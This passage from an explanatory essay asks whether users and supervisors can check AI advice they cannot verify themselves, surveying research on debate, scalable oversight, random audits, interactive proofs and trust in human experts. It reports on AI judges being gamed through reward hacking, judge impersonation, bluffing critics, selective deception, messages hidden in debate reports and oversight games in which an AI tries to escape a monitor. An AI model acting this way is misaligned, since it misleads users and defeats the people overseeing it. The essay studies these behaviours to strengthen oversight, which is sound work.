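Supervisors can also combine several people's judgements. After collecting individual answers, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's answer by their confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When participants actually discussed the question after a debate, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), although their confidence rose.

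Weighting people's answers by their confidence makes sense after a debate, since those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. After consultancy, average confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly. The translator may well feel surer about her home office after questioning the assistant about it, but her confidence is poor evidence that she is right.

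AI judges gained less than people did. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models' training data probably included many of the facts, so the debates gave them less new information. Developers often use models as judges because people are slow and expensive, but these results give them little reason to assume that a method that makes people better judges will do the same for models.

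The questions were also simple in that each depended on a fact participants could have looked up if the instructions had allowed it. A long chain of reasoning could be much harder to judge. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts verify them.

### When an opponent helps

Earlier experiments on debate had produced conflicting results. According to Carro and colleagues, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could draw on a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges under similar conditions. But when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested judges who had the same information as the debaters that year, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters passing on evidence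 the judge lacked, which is useful but doesn't show that a judge can follow reasoning beyond her own ability.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate works when nothing is hidden. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic, another instance of the same model, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The comparison condition, consultancy, has no critic. It is closer to ordinary use than consultancy where researchers assign the answer, because the proposer defends an answer it came up with itself.

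The researchers scored judges using macro-F1, here on a 100-point scale, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
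|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Chance could explain the last two changes, and the first one shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when both conditions hold. This is a reasonable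 hypothesis, but there were only five pairings, and the two conditions held together or failed together in every one, so the data can't separate their effects.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap. More advocacy is therefore a poor substitute for a good objection from a critic, which helps only if the judge checks it.

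### Rewarding the wrong thing

Elasky and colleagues measured how well judges label answers, but did not train any model on the labels. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train on judges' labels in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces human raters. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

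The researchers trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy improved at first and then fell. The model learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete.

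Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers had frozen the judge, so experience could not have changed it, and the difference must have come from the answers it was reading. Users, unlike the frozen judge, may also check less after a run of good results.

The researchers then added a critic, trained from the same model, which earned reward whenever the judge rejected the answer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy then stayed high, which matters more because a developer who doesn't know the right answers wouldn't know to stop training at the peak.

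Critics can exploit judges too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. With a weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff, inventing quotations and claiming that its opponent had misread the question. Letting the opponent reply helped the weakened judge, even though the replies were often aggressive too. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will produce models that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

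They also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that it could learn to recognise correct solutions. So the judge's weakness let errors through and also made it hard to convince the judge of the truth, which is a problem for the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

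Other researchers accept that the labels will be poor and study what a strong model learns from them. Elasky and colleagues credit Burns and colleagues (2024) with showing that weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, can bring out the stronger model's abilities. It can work because the stronger model may learn the intended task instead of copying the weak model's mistakes. This gives some support to the optimists in Cotra's account, who expect honesty on checkable answers to extend to answers people can't check. But if the weak model's mistakes are consistent, the stronger model could also learn to predict and repeat them, which earns more reward than answering correctly.

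### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

The systems in these experiments were only somewhat more capable than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They had pairs of models play four games in which a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it:

- In Mafia, villagers have to work out which player is secretly killing them.
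- In Debate, a judge has to pick the debater who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden malicious function in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues rated the models as chess players are rated. On this scale, called Elo, a Guard with a rating E_G beats a Houdini with a rating E_H with probability

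1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard has an even chance of winning against a Houdini with the same rating, and about a one in eleven chance against a Houdini rated 400 points higher. The researchers rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini in each game, and compared these ratings with the model's general ability according to a public chatbot ranking.

The games differed in who gained more from general ability. In the main Debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the auditors, because stronger attackers produced more backdoors that worked, though they were no better at hiding them.

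The researchers then used the fitted ratings to study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Three steps with an 80% chance each would succeed together only 51% of the time (0.8³). For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of success:

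| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Oversight had nearly stopped working even in debate, which had by far the best result, because a judge who was right 51.7% of the time did barely better than one who tossed a coin. The estimates generally fall further as the capability gap grows.

These numbers are extrapolations from simple games. The researchers told the models to deceive, which may not produce the same behaviour as deception learned in training, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the trends continue in a straight line. The direction of the trend is more believable than the exact figures. It is also worse for users than for developers, because developers can at least use last year's model to help judge this year's, while the translator's own knowledge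 of tax law doesn't improve when a new model comes out.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

So far the opponent has been able to find the flaw and needed only to convince the judge. Barnes and Christiano describe a worse case in *Debate update*. They tested debate with human debaters and judges and fixed several problems with the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

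The problem arises because debates about hard questions can't cover everything. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI's reasoning may be short in a form another AI can follow, but far too long to write out in steps a human could judge. The debaters could therefore break the question into smaller and smaller parts and follow only one path, down to a part simple enough for the human to judge. This works if the honest debater knows which part is wrong and can steer the debate towards it.

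Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe an idealised version of the difficulty in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A debater breaks a problem into parts and answers each. Only one answer is wrong, and neither debater could find it with any feasible amount of computation.

They illustrate this with the problem of factoring large numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. He divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. His opponent can quickly prove with the Miller-Rabin test that the number isn't prime, so she knows one of them is false. But to say which, she would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers this large. The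 dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either. If his opponent has to pick one for the judge to examine, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one.

In this case the judge could run the Miller-Rabin test as well. Most questions have no such test, and the opponent can only insist that the argument has a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't rely on her claim alone.

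Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose that the opponent instead estimate how likely each part is to be right, without having to find the error. Like much of the theory of debate, their proposal builds on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a weak checker can test a powerful prover's claims.

Obfuscated arguments partly weaken the argument's fourth premise and partly support it. A system can use them to deceive even if it could not itself point to the flaw in its reasoning, so deception takes less skill than one might think. They also show that asking for more detail can backfire. If the assistant supports the translator's home-office claim with forty sub-claims, one of them false, she can check for a week and still probably stop before she reaches the false one. A long answer with no visible errors should therefore reassure her less than a short one that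 depends on a single rule she can look up.

### What a supervisor can do that a user can't

One option for a supervisor is to bring in a second AI and reward it for finding mistakes in the first one's advice. The translator could similarly ask a rival company's assistant to criticise the advice she was given, which would probably be more useful than asking her own assistant to defend it again. But according to Elasky and colleagues, this works only if the critic is better than she is at spotting bad advice and she can check its objection. She also can't train the critic, and Kenton and colleagues report that using an off-the-shelf critic during training did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might also work together to deceive the judge. Even without colluding, two assistants could share a mistake because their raters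 had the same gaps in their knowledge.

A supervisor can also ask a thousand fresh copies of the system the same question, telling half that the user is a tax inspector and half that the user is a translator, and check whether the translators get worse advice. This would test the argument's third premise directly, although the system might detect the test or have learned to give everyone the same wrong answer. The translator herself could pose as an inspector once or twice, but she would learn little from so few answers, and earlier conversations may already have revealed her job to the assistant.

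Most importantly, the supervisor can change the system by training it. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, because the easiest way to win the judge's approval was to solve the problem correctly. They call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction is probably much easier to override than a habit produced by earlier training. The translator can't train her assistant, so if she catches it misleading her, she can only correct it for the rest of the conversation or stop using it.

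But supervisors' mistakes affect more people. If the translator wrongly claims her spare room, she may have to repay the tax. If raters regularly approve the same bad advice, training can spread it to everyone who asks and, as Wen and colleagues found, make it more convincing. A developer may therefore find it worth paying for an opponent, a panel of judges or a thousand fresh copies, even though no single user could justify the expense.

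A user can also be a supervisor. Many chatbots let people rate an answer with a thumbs-up, and the developer may train the next model on those ratings. If the translator trusts the home-office advice when she shouldn't, and gives it a thumbs-up because it sounded helpful, her mistaken approval becomes part of that training.

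## Whether a less capable party can still check a more capable one

The argument's fourth premise is that nothing a user does within the interaction will expose a deceptive system. Most experiments so far support it, since people who know little about a subject are poor judges of arguments about it. But users can test some claims without judging any argument. For example, someone who could never work out a safe's combination can still test a suggested one by trying it. If the door stays shut, the combination is wrong, no matter how clever the person who suggested it is.

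Some mathematical results are also much easier to check than to produce. Multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) with 1,000 rows each takes about 2 billion additions and multiplications. To check a result, the checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies the second table by it, and then multiplies the first table by the column this produces. Multiplying the claimed result by the original random column should give the same answer. One such test takes about 6 million operations, and a wrong result fails it with a probability of at least one half. Ten tests therefore take 3% of the work and have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing a wrong result. Rusins Freivalds published this method in 1977, and it works equally well however capable the system that produced the result is.

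A less capable user can therefore sometimes check a more capable system. How much this helps depends on how many of the questions people ask AI systems allow such a test.

### Questions the other side can't prepare for

Suppose a wine merchant claims that two bottles contain different wines, and a customer who can't taste any difference wonders whether to believe him. Out of his sight, she tosses a coin to choose a bottle and pours a glass from it, then asks him which bottle it came from. He will be right every time if the wines differ and he can taste the difference. But if the wines are the same, he can only guess, so his chance of being right for ten glasses in a row is 1 in 1,024, however good his palate is.

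The customer has carried out an interactive proof, a protocol that much of the theory of debate builds on. In a good one, a more powerful prover can convince a weaker verifier of true statements, but false ones fail with high probability, whatever the prover does. Where such a protocol exists, the fourth premise is false, because the user can expose the lie by asking questions.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) apply the idea to a person questioning a single language model. In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every condition that must hold for the claim to be true, such as a speaker being available at a given time or two sessions in the same room not overlapping. The organiser then picks a condition at random, asks the model for the relevant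 entries, and compares them with the original records.

Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. Each random check has a 1/20 chance of finding the conflict, so the chance of missing it in *n* independent checks is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 59 checks (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%). The model's ability doesn't change these odds, because the model controls neither the random draw nor the records.

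The organiser could instead check each of the 20 items once. Random checks are a poor way to find a single flaw because they often repeat items that have already passed. They are more useful when the list is long and flaws are common. If 5% of the requirements fail, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, whether the list has 20 items or 20 million.

Chen, Kalai and Xi rely on this in the protocols of *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). They call a result robust if it would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements behind it were wrong. To pass off a false result as robust, someone must falsify more than that share of the judgements, so a few spot checks will probably find a false one. Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can sometimes make a result robust. But there is no general way to do this when a result depends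 on every judgement being right, as with the conference schedule or a contract that a single bad clause can ruin. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

Checking a robust result can take far fewer judgements than producing it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof-of-concept experiment on computations that used up to 67 million judgements from a simple image classifier. The verifier needed a median of about 76 of them. Before each question, the method returns the prover to a saved earlier state, so its answer can't depend on what else the verifier has asked. Users can roughly imitate this by asking each question in a new conversation. However, Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset, and a user may not know what her assistant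 remembers.

### Checkers who make mistakes

The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes an error. Zhang and colleagues' protocol allows for a person who sometimes misreads a record and an honest model that sometimes cites the wrong one. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by a factor that depends on how likely a false claim was to fail that check. For the schedule with 20 requirements and a perfect checker, the factor is 1/0.95. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 20, and rejects it if any check fails or he runs out of time first.

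The user has two proven guarantees. With the threshold at 20, the probability that he accepts a false claim is at most 5%, even if the model adapts its answers to everything he has asked. The probability that he accepts a true claim is at least the probability that, in every round, the model answers adequately and he checks correctly.

Both guarantees need a known minimum for how reliably the checker carries out each check. This minimum has to hold even if the model presents accurate answers in a way that makes the checker more likely to make mistakes. The limit on accepting false claims also needs a known minimum chance that each check would expose a false claim. The guarantee for true claims also needs an honest model with known reliability and enough time to reach the threshold.

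Modest error rates can make the guarantee for true claims almost worthless. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, he needs 66 passes instead of 59. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is then 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.1%. To raise that guarantee to 80%, he could make no more than about one mistake in 265 checks. The true chance may be higher because some mistakes do no harm, but this is not guaranteed.

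Zhang and colleagues report simulations, with no human participants, in which one language model questioned another without the random checks or the scoring rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of the answers. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model, a difference that chance could explain. On a harder set of questions, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. Free questioning can therefore work well when the checker has some knowledge of the subject and fail completely when it has none. The mathematical guarantees require the right kind of check, which few conversations with an AI assistant include.

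### Auditing a few answers at random

Tax advice doesn't come with a complete list of requirements, but the translator can still use random selection. She can check 300 of her assistant's 1,000 answers herself. She can afford to have an accountant check only a few of the other 700, so she picks those at random after the assistant has answered.

An aligned assistant gets 2% of these wrong and a selective one gets 22% wrong. Each error the accountant finds therefore multiplies the odds of deception by 0.22 / 0.02 = 11, and each correct answer multiplies them by 0.78 / 0.98, or about 0.796. In natural logarithms, an error adds 2.398 and a correct answer subtracts 0.228. If the assistant is in fact selective, the average gain per audit is

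0.22 × 2.398 − 0.78 × 0.228 ≈ 0.350

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total of 2.996, and 2.996 / 0.350 ≈ 8.6, so the accountant needs about nine audits. When the assistant could predict her checks and misjudged only 1 in 100 of them, the same evidence took about 30,000 audits. The accountant can be less capable than the assistant, as long as she can settle the questions drawn and the assistant can't predict which ones they will be.

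Nine audits is an average, and a selective assistant has about a 62% chance of making at least two errors in nine audited answers. Two errors would raise the translator's estimate of the probability that the assistant is deceptive from 10% to 73%. With 20 audits, her chance of getting evidence of at least 20 to 1 rises to 85%. If she audited nine answers and all were right, her estimate would fall to about 1.4%, whereas 300 good results from her own predictable checks left it at 10%.

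The assumption that the assistant can tell which answers will go unchecked fails here, but this doesn't contradict the fourth premise, because the accountant is outside the interaction. The translator also no longer relies only on what she observes in use, so her reason for trust comes from outside, as the argument requires. Yet she needs surprisingly little outside evidence. Routinely checking all 700 answers may be too expensive, but checking a sample large enough to reveal widespread deception is not.

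The figure of nine depends on favourable assumptions. If the accountant misjudges one in ten of both the right and the wrong answers, the translator needs about 32 audits, and more if the accountant tends to miss the same errors as the people who rated the assistant's answers in training. An aligned assistant can also make honest mistakes on hard questions. If it got 10% of the 700 wrong instead of 2%, distinguishing it from a selective one would take about 48 audits. If it got 22% wrong, she could not distinguish the two by the number of errors. She would still learn from the audits that more than a fifth of this advice is wrong, which may be reason enough to stop relying on it.

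### When nobody can supply the answer

Even without an expert, comparing several systems may expose a deceptive one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict what others will answer. Honest, informed answers should make other answers easier to predict. After the researchers trained a model to deceive, a model about one-sixtieth its size, with only 135 million parameters, could use these scores to undo most of the damage. The method resisted deception better as the capability gap grew, while models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

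This is good evidence that a weak checker with the right method can do better than a stronger one that relies on its own judgement. But in the training experiment, three of the four models that supplied answers were honest. The theorems don't cover models that collude, and models that share a mistake would also agree with each other. The researchers confirmed their results on questions with known answers.

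Even a group of honest advisers can't settle some questions. If the assistant recommends a pension because it will pay more over thirty years, the translator will find out whether that was true only when it's too late to change her mind. She could audit its forecasts for next year, but a system can be honest about these and misleading about the distant ones. Strategic advice is also hard to check because she can't see what would have happened otherwise, for example if she had kept freelancing instead of taking the agency job it recommended. And if she asks whether to accept less money for more time with her family, an accountant can correct the figures, but the answer also depends on what she values.

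Zhang and colleagues exclude questions of this kind from their guarantees. Breaking a question into smaller parts doesn't always help. They cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. The translator's accountant might similarly approve every figure in a business plan without being able to tell whether the plan is good.

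Good results on questions that somebody can settle don't guarantee good results on the rest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training which rewards a model only for its behaviour may produce a model that gives the answers its evaluator would approve rather than the ones it believes, even if every reward is correct. Nobody can distinguish the two kinds of answer in training, where the evaluator is always right, but they differ on questions the evaluator would get wrong. Like Santos-Grueiro's theorem about tests, the proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

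Suppose the accountant can settle only 500 of the translator's 700 unchecked answers. An assistant that misled her only on the other 200 would pass every audit at the same rate as an aligned one, so the likelihood ratio would again be 1. Better tools can reduce the number of answers she can't settle. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had to infer its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, within about a degree of where they had placed it.

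### Rare lies and selected truths

A system that expected random audits could mislead less often and lie only when it matters most. If only one of the 700 answers is misleading, nine random audits have a 9 in 700 chance of finding it, or 1.3%. To have a 95% chance, the translator would have to audit 665 answers. She can improve her odds by always auditing the answers with the most money at stake and choosing the rest at random. If the assistant predicts that it can't safely lie about a large deduction, it has a reason to be honest about it. This works only if someone can settle the high-stakes question, which would rule out the pension question.

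An audit can also confirm that every answer is correct but miss how the assistant chose them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who argues that it is unsafe may be right, but may also choose evidence that points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and an opponent objects if one is too inaccurate. The debater can hide a message in these reports by shifting each one slightly in a direction that depends on the message. The shifts barely affect its chance of winning, but over many rounds they can convey a lot of information.

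Holland and colleagues ran no experiments, and they measure how much the debate reveals about the hidden issue, not whether anyone comes to believe something false. As a partial remedy, they propose averaging the errors over many reports. Averaging 100 reports lets the verifier detect a consistent slant about a tenth as large as one detectable in a single report, but the verifier has to do more work.

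The translator's accountant could confirm that all nine answers were lawful without noticing that each one required the same paid software. She might notice if she looked at the answers together, or if the translator asked what she would have advised instead. A better question can therefore let an auditor check more of the assistant's behaviour.

The fourth premise therefore depends on whether somebody can audit what a user asks for, rather than on how much more intelligent the system is than the user. A system vastly more capable than the translator couldn't reliably trick her into accepting a wrong matrix product, while a mediocre salesman can mislead her about a pension that pays out in thirty years. Greater capability still makes the problem worse, because people will ask a more capable system for more advice that nobody can audit, and because it may be better at finding the errors that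 auditors miss.

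## Whether the argument would also rule out trust in human experts

When the translator couldn't check her AI assistant, the remedy has been to pay an accountant, but she can't check the accountant either. If he says her spare room qualifies as an office, she is no better able to tell whether he is right than if the assistant had said it. Like a deceptive assistant, a dishonest accountant would get her sums and deadlines right, because she would notice if he didn't. Patients have the same problem with doctors, and car owners with mechanics.

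If the translator has no grounds to trust an adviser who could mislead her without her noticing, then it seems that nobody has grounds to trust any expert who knows much more than they do. But people trust their doctors every day and are mostly right to, so at least one of the argument's premises must be false.

This is a good objection, but it doesn't show which premise is false, or that the same premise is false for AI. The first premise is that users learn about a system only from what they observe in use. The translator knows things about accountants that she didn't learn by watching hers, such as that they have to pass exams and that clients can sue them. If her trust rests on facts like these, the first premise is false for accountants but may still be true for her AI assistant. If it rests on her accountant's manner, explanations and past accuracy, the argument is doubtful, because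 an assistant can offer all of those too.

### Experts who cheat where nobody can check

In 1973 the economists Darby and Karni introduced the term "credence good" for a product or service whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after receiving it. Buyers can inspect clothes before they pay and can judge a wine once they drink it, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. But a car owner may never find out whether she needed new brakes. When users can't check an AI assistant's output, that output is a credence good too.

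A taxi ride in an unfamiliar city is a credence good that researchers can check afterwards by working out the best route and the correct fare. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) used this to measure cheating in Athens. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes how five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes. Sometimes they just named their destination in Greek, and sometimes they added that they didn't know the city. At other times they said both things in English, which suggested that they didn't know Greek taxi fares either.

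| Passenger's apparent knowledge | Detours | Share overcharged for the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the city and the fares | Rare | About 5% |
| Knows the fares but not the city | About twice as long on average | About 5% |
| Knows neither | About twice as long on average | About 20% |

Most of the drivers were honest, but those who cheated mostly did so where the passenger seemed unable to check. A Greek from another city tended to get a longer ride but a correct bill, because the same fares apply all over Greece. The drivers needed only a sentence or two to judge what a passenger could check. This is selective error, so the argument's third premise describes something that some people already do.

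A passenger would have had trouble noticing any of this during the ride. An earlier working paper by Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) covers a smaller set of rides, on which each passenger carried a hidden GPS logger. The researchers used the recorded routes to calculate the correct fares. The average ride of 12.9 km included about 1 km of unnecessary detour, which a stranger to the city would probably miss.

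These findings help other passengers decide how far to trust drivers they have never met. A tourist who has read them knows that about one foreigner in five paid too much and that most drivers were honest. Because this information comes from a sample of many drivers, it doesn't depend on how friendly her own driver seems. A similar estimate would be harder to produce for AI assistants. Thousands of taxi drivers work in Athens, but a few AI models can serve millions of users, so researchers have few separate cases to count.

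Something similar may happen in medicine. The working paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. This is weaker evidence of cheating, since doctors may avoid surgery for other reasons, and a surgeon who recommends too many operations may be too cautious rather than dishonest.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

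Some philosophers would answer the objection by denying that trust needs any special grounds. Tyler Burge, for example, holds that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, doesn't reject this but shows how easily people can lose this entitlement. Suppose someone sits in a parked car with his eyes closed and hears a man describe the passing traffic. The listener may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the man is blindfolded.

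Goldman wanted to know how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that such trust is necessarily blind. Goldman suggested five sources of evidence that might make it less so:

1. the arguments the experts give;
2. whether other experts agree with them;
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including their formal credentials;
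4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero considers cases where the layperson also has reason to doubt the expert's motives. He separates whether someone is an expert from whether she sincerely says what she believes, which is close to the distinction between competence and alignment. Three of Goldman's sources of evidence (arguments, credentials and track records) mainly help the layperson judge competence, which a capable deceptive system has.

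Goldman admits that a layperson usually can't judge an expert's argument directly, because it depends on what he calls esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can assess. But she can watch the experts debate, and if one always has an answer to the other's objections while the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Even if a deceptive AI's fluent answers do come from superior knowledge, they don't show how it is using that knowledge.

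Credentials have the same weakness. Guerrero thinks they help very little in judging sincerity, since professional bodies tend to punish only flagrant misconduct. An exam may also reveal less about an AI's competence than about a person's. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has misunderstood a question. Examiners know this from long experience with people, but they have much less experience with AI systems.

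Goldman suggests that track records may be the best of the five sources, because statements that only experts can check at first sometimes become easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether people in Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Likewise, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the car runs after the repair.

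But these successes may not show whether the advice that matters was sound. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, observes that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic is good at fitting them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A mechanic who wanted to cheat would also fit the new pads properly. In Sobel's model of friends and enemies, a hostile adviser likewise has a reason to be accurate at first.

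Track records can mislead people even when everyone is honest and the records are complete. In *Track Records*, Huang reports a computer simulation in which agents estimate how often a coin lands heads. The agents differ in how well they reason, and they can all see how accurate the others' predictions have been. When they also took into account the opinions of those with the best records, the group became less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because it settled too early on the views of a few individuals. Users who all follow the AI model with the best record so far could make the same mistake.

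Evidence about an expert's interests can help a layperson judge whether the expert is sincere. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader doesn't need to understand oncology to use this. Similarly, a user who learned that hotels were paying the developer of her holiday assistant would know which recommendations to doubt. But if the deception arose in training, disclosing who paid whom wouldn't reveal it, and the developer might not know about it either.

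### Second opinions from copies

The remaining source is agreement among experts, which can be very good evidence, but only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if a thousand followers agree with him, their agreement provides no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

He proves this with Bayes' rule. Suppose an adviser approves 80% of the deductions that the law allows and 20% of those it doesn't. If the translator begins by thinking that her deduction is as likely to be lawful as not, his approval multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which makes her 80% confident. She then asks a second adviser, who approves it too. Her odds now grow by a further factor:

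chance that the second adviser approves if the first is right / chance that the second approves if the first is wrong

| Second adviser | Approves if the first is right | Approves if the first is wrong | Her confidence after both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accountant | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Another AI model with similar training | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Exact copy of the first adviser | 100% | 100% | 80% |

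The percentages in the table are invented, but the last row holds whatever the numbers are. Goldman adds that the second adviser's agreement can be useless even if he doesn't always follow the first. If he follows the first only 40% of the time, but is equally likely to do so whether the first is right or wrong, his agreement adds nothing.

If the translator opens ten conversations with the same assistant, she is consulting ten copies of one model. Their answers may vary a little because models usually generate text partly at random, and asking several times can reveal that an answer is uncertain. But if the model has been trained to approve rooms where guests sleep, all ten copies will tend to approve hers.

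Human experts aren't fully independent either. Accountants learn from the same textbooks, and Goldman thinks people in the same field very often share influences. The difference between two accountants and two AI models is therefore one of degree, and developers could reduce it by using different training data and raters. Copies of one model are less independent of each other than any two members of a human profession, because even close colleagues have had separate lives.

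Copying also changes how failures are distributed. Imagine 100,000 clients divided among many accountants, of whom 1 in 100 is dishonest. About 1,000 clients will get dishonest advice, and some of them will eventually move to an honest accountant, who may notice what the last one did. If all 100,000 instead use one assistant with a 1 in 100 chance of being deceptive, the expected number of victims is still 1,000, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000. If everyone is deceived, the clients can't expose the deception by comparing the advice they received.

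### Liability

Competition may also keep experts honest, but experiments suggest that it isn't enough on its own. Dulleck and colleagues set up a market for credence goods with 936 participants and tested several possible safeguards. These included liability, which requires the seller to provide something good enough to solve the buyer's problem, and verifiability, which lets the buyer see what the seller has provided, so the seller can't charge for more than that.

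In theory, either liability or verifiability should make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability was crucial, while verifiability had a minor effect at best. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition drove down prices and increased trade, but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

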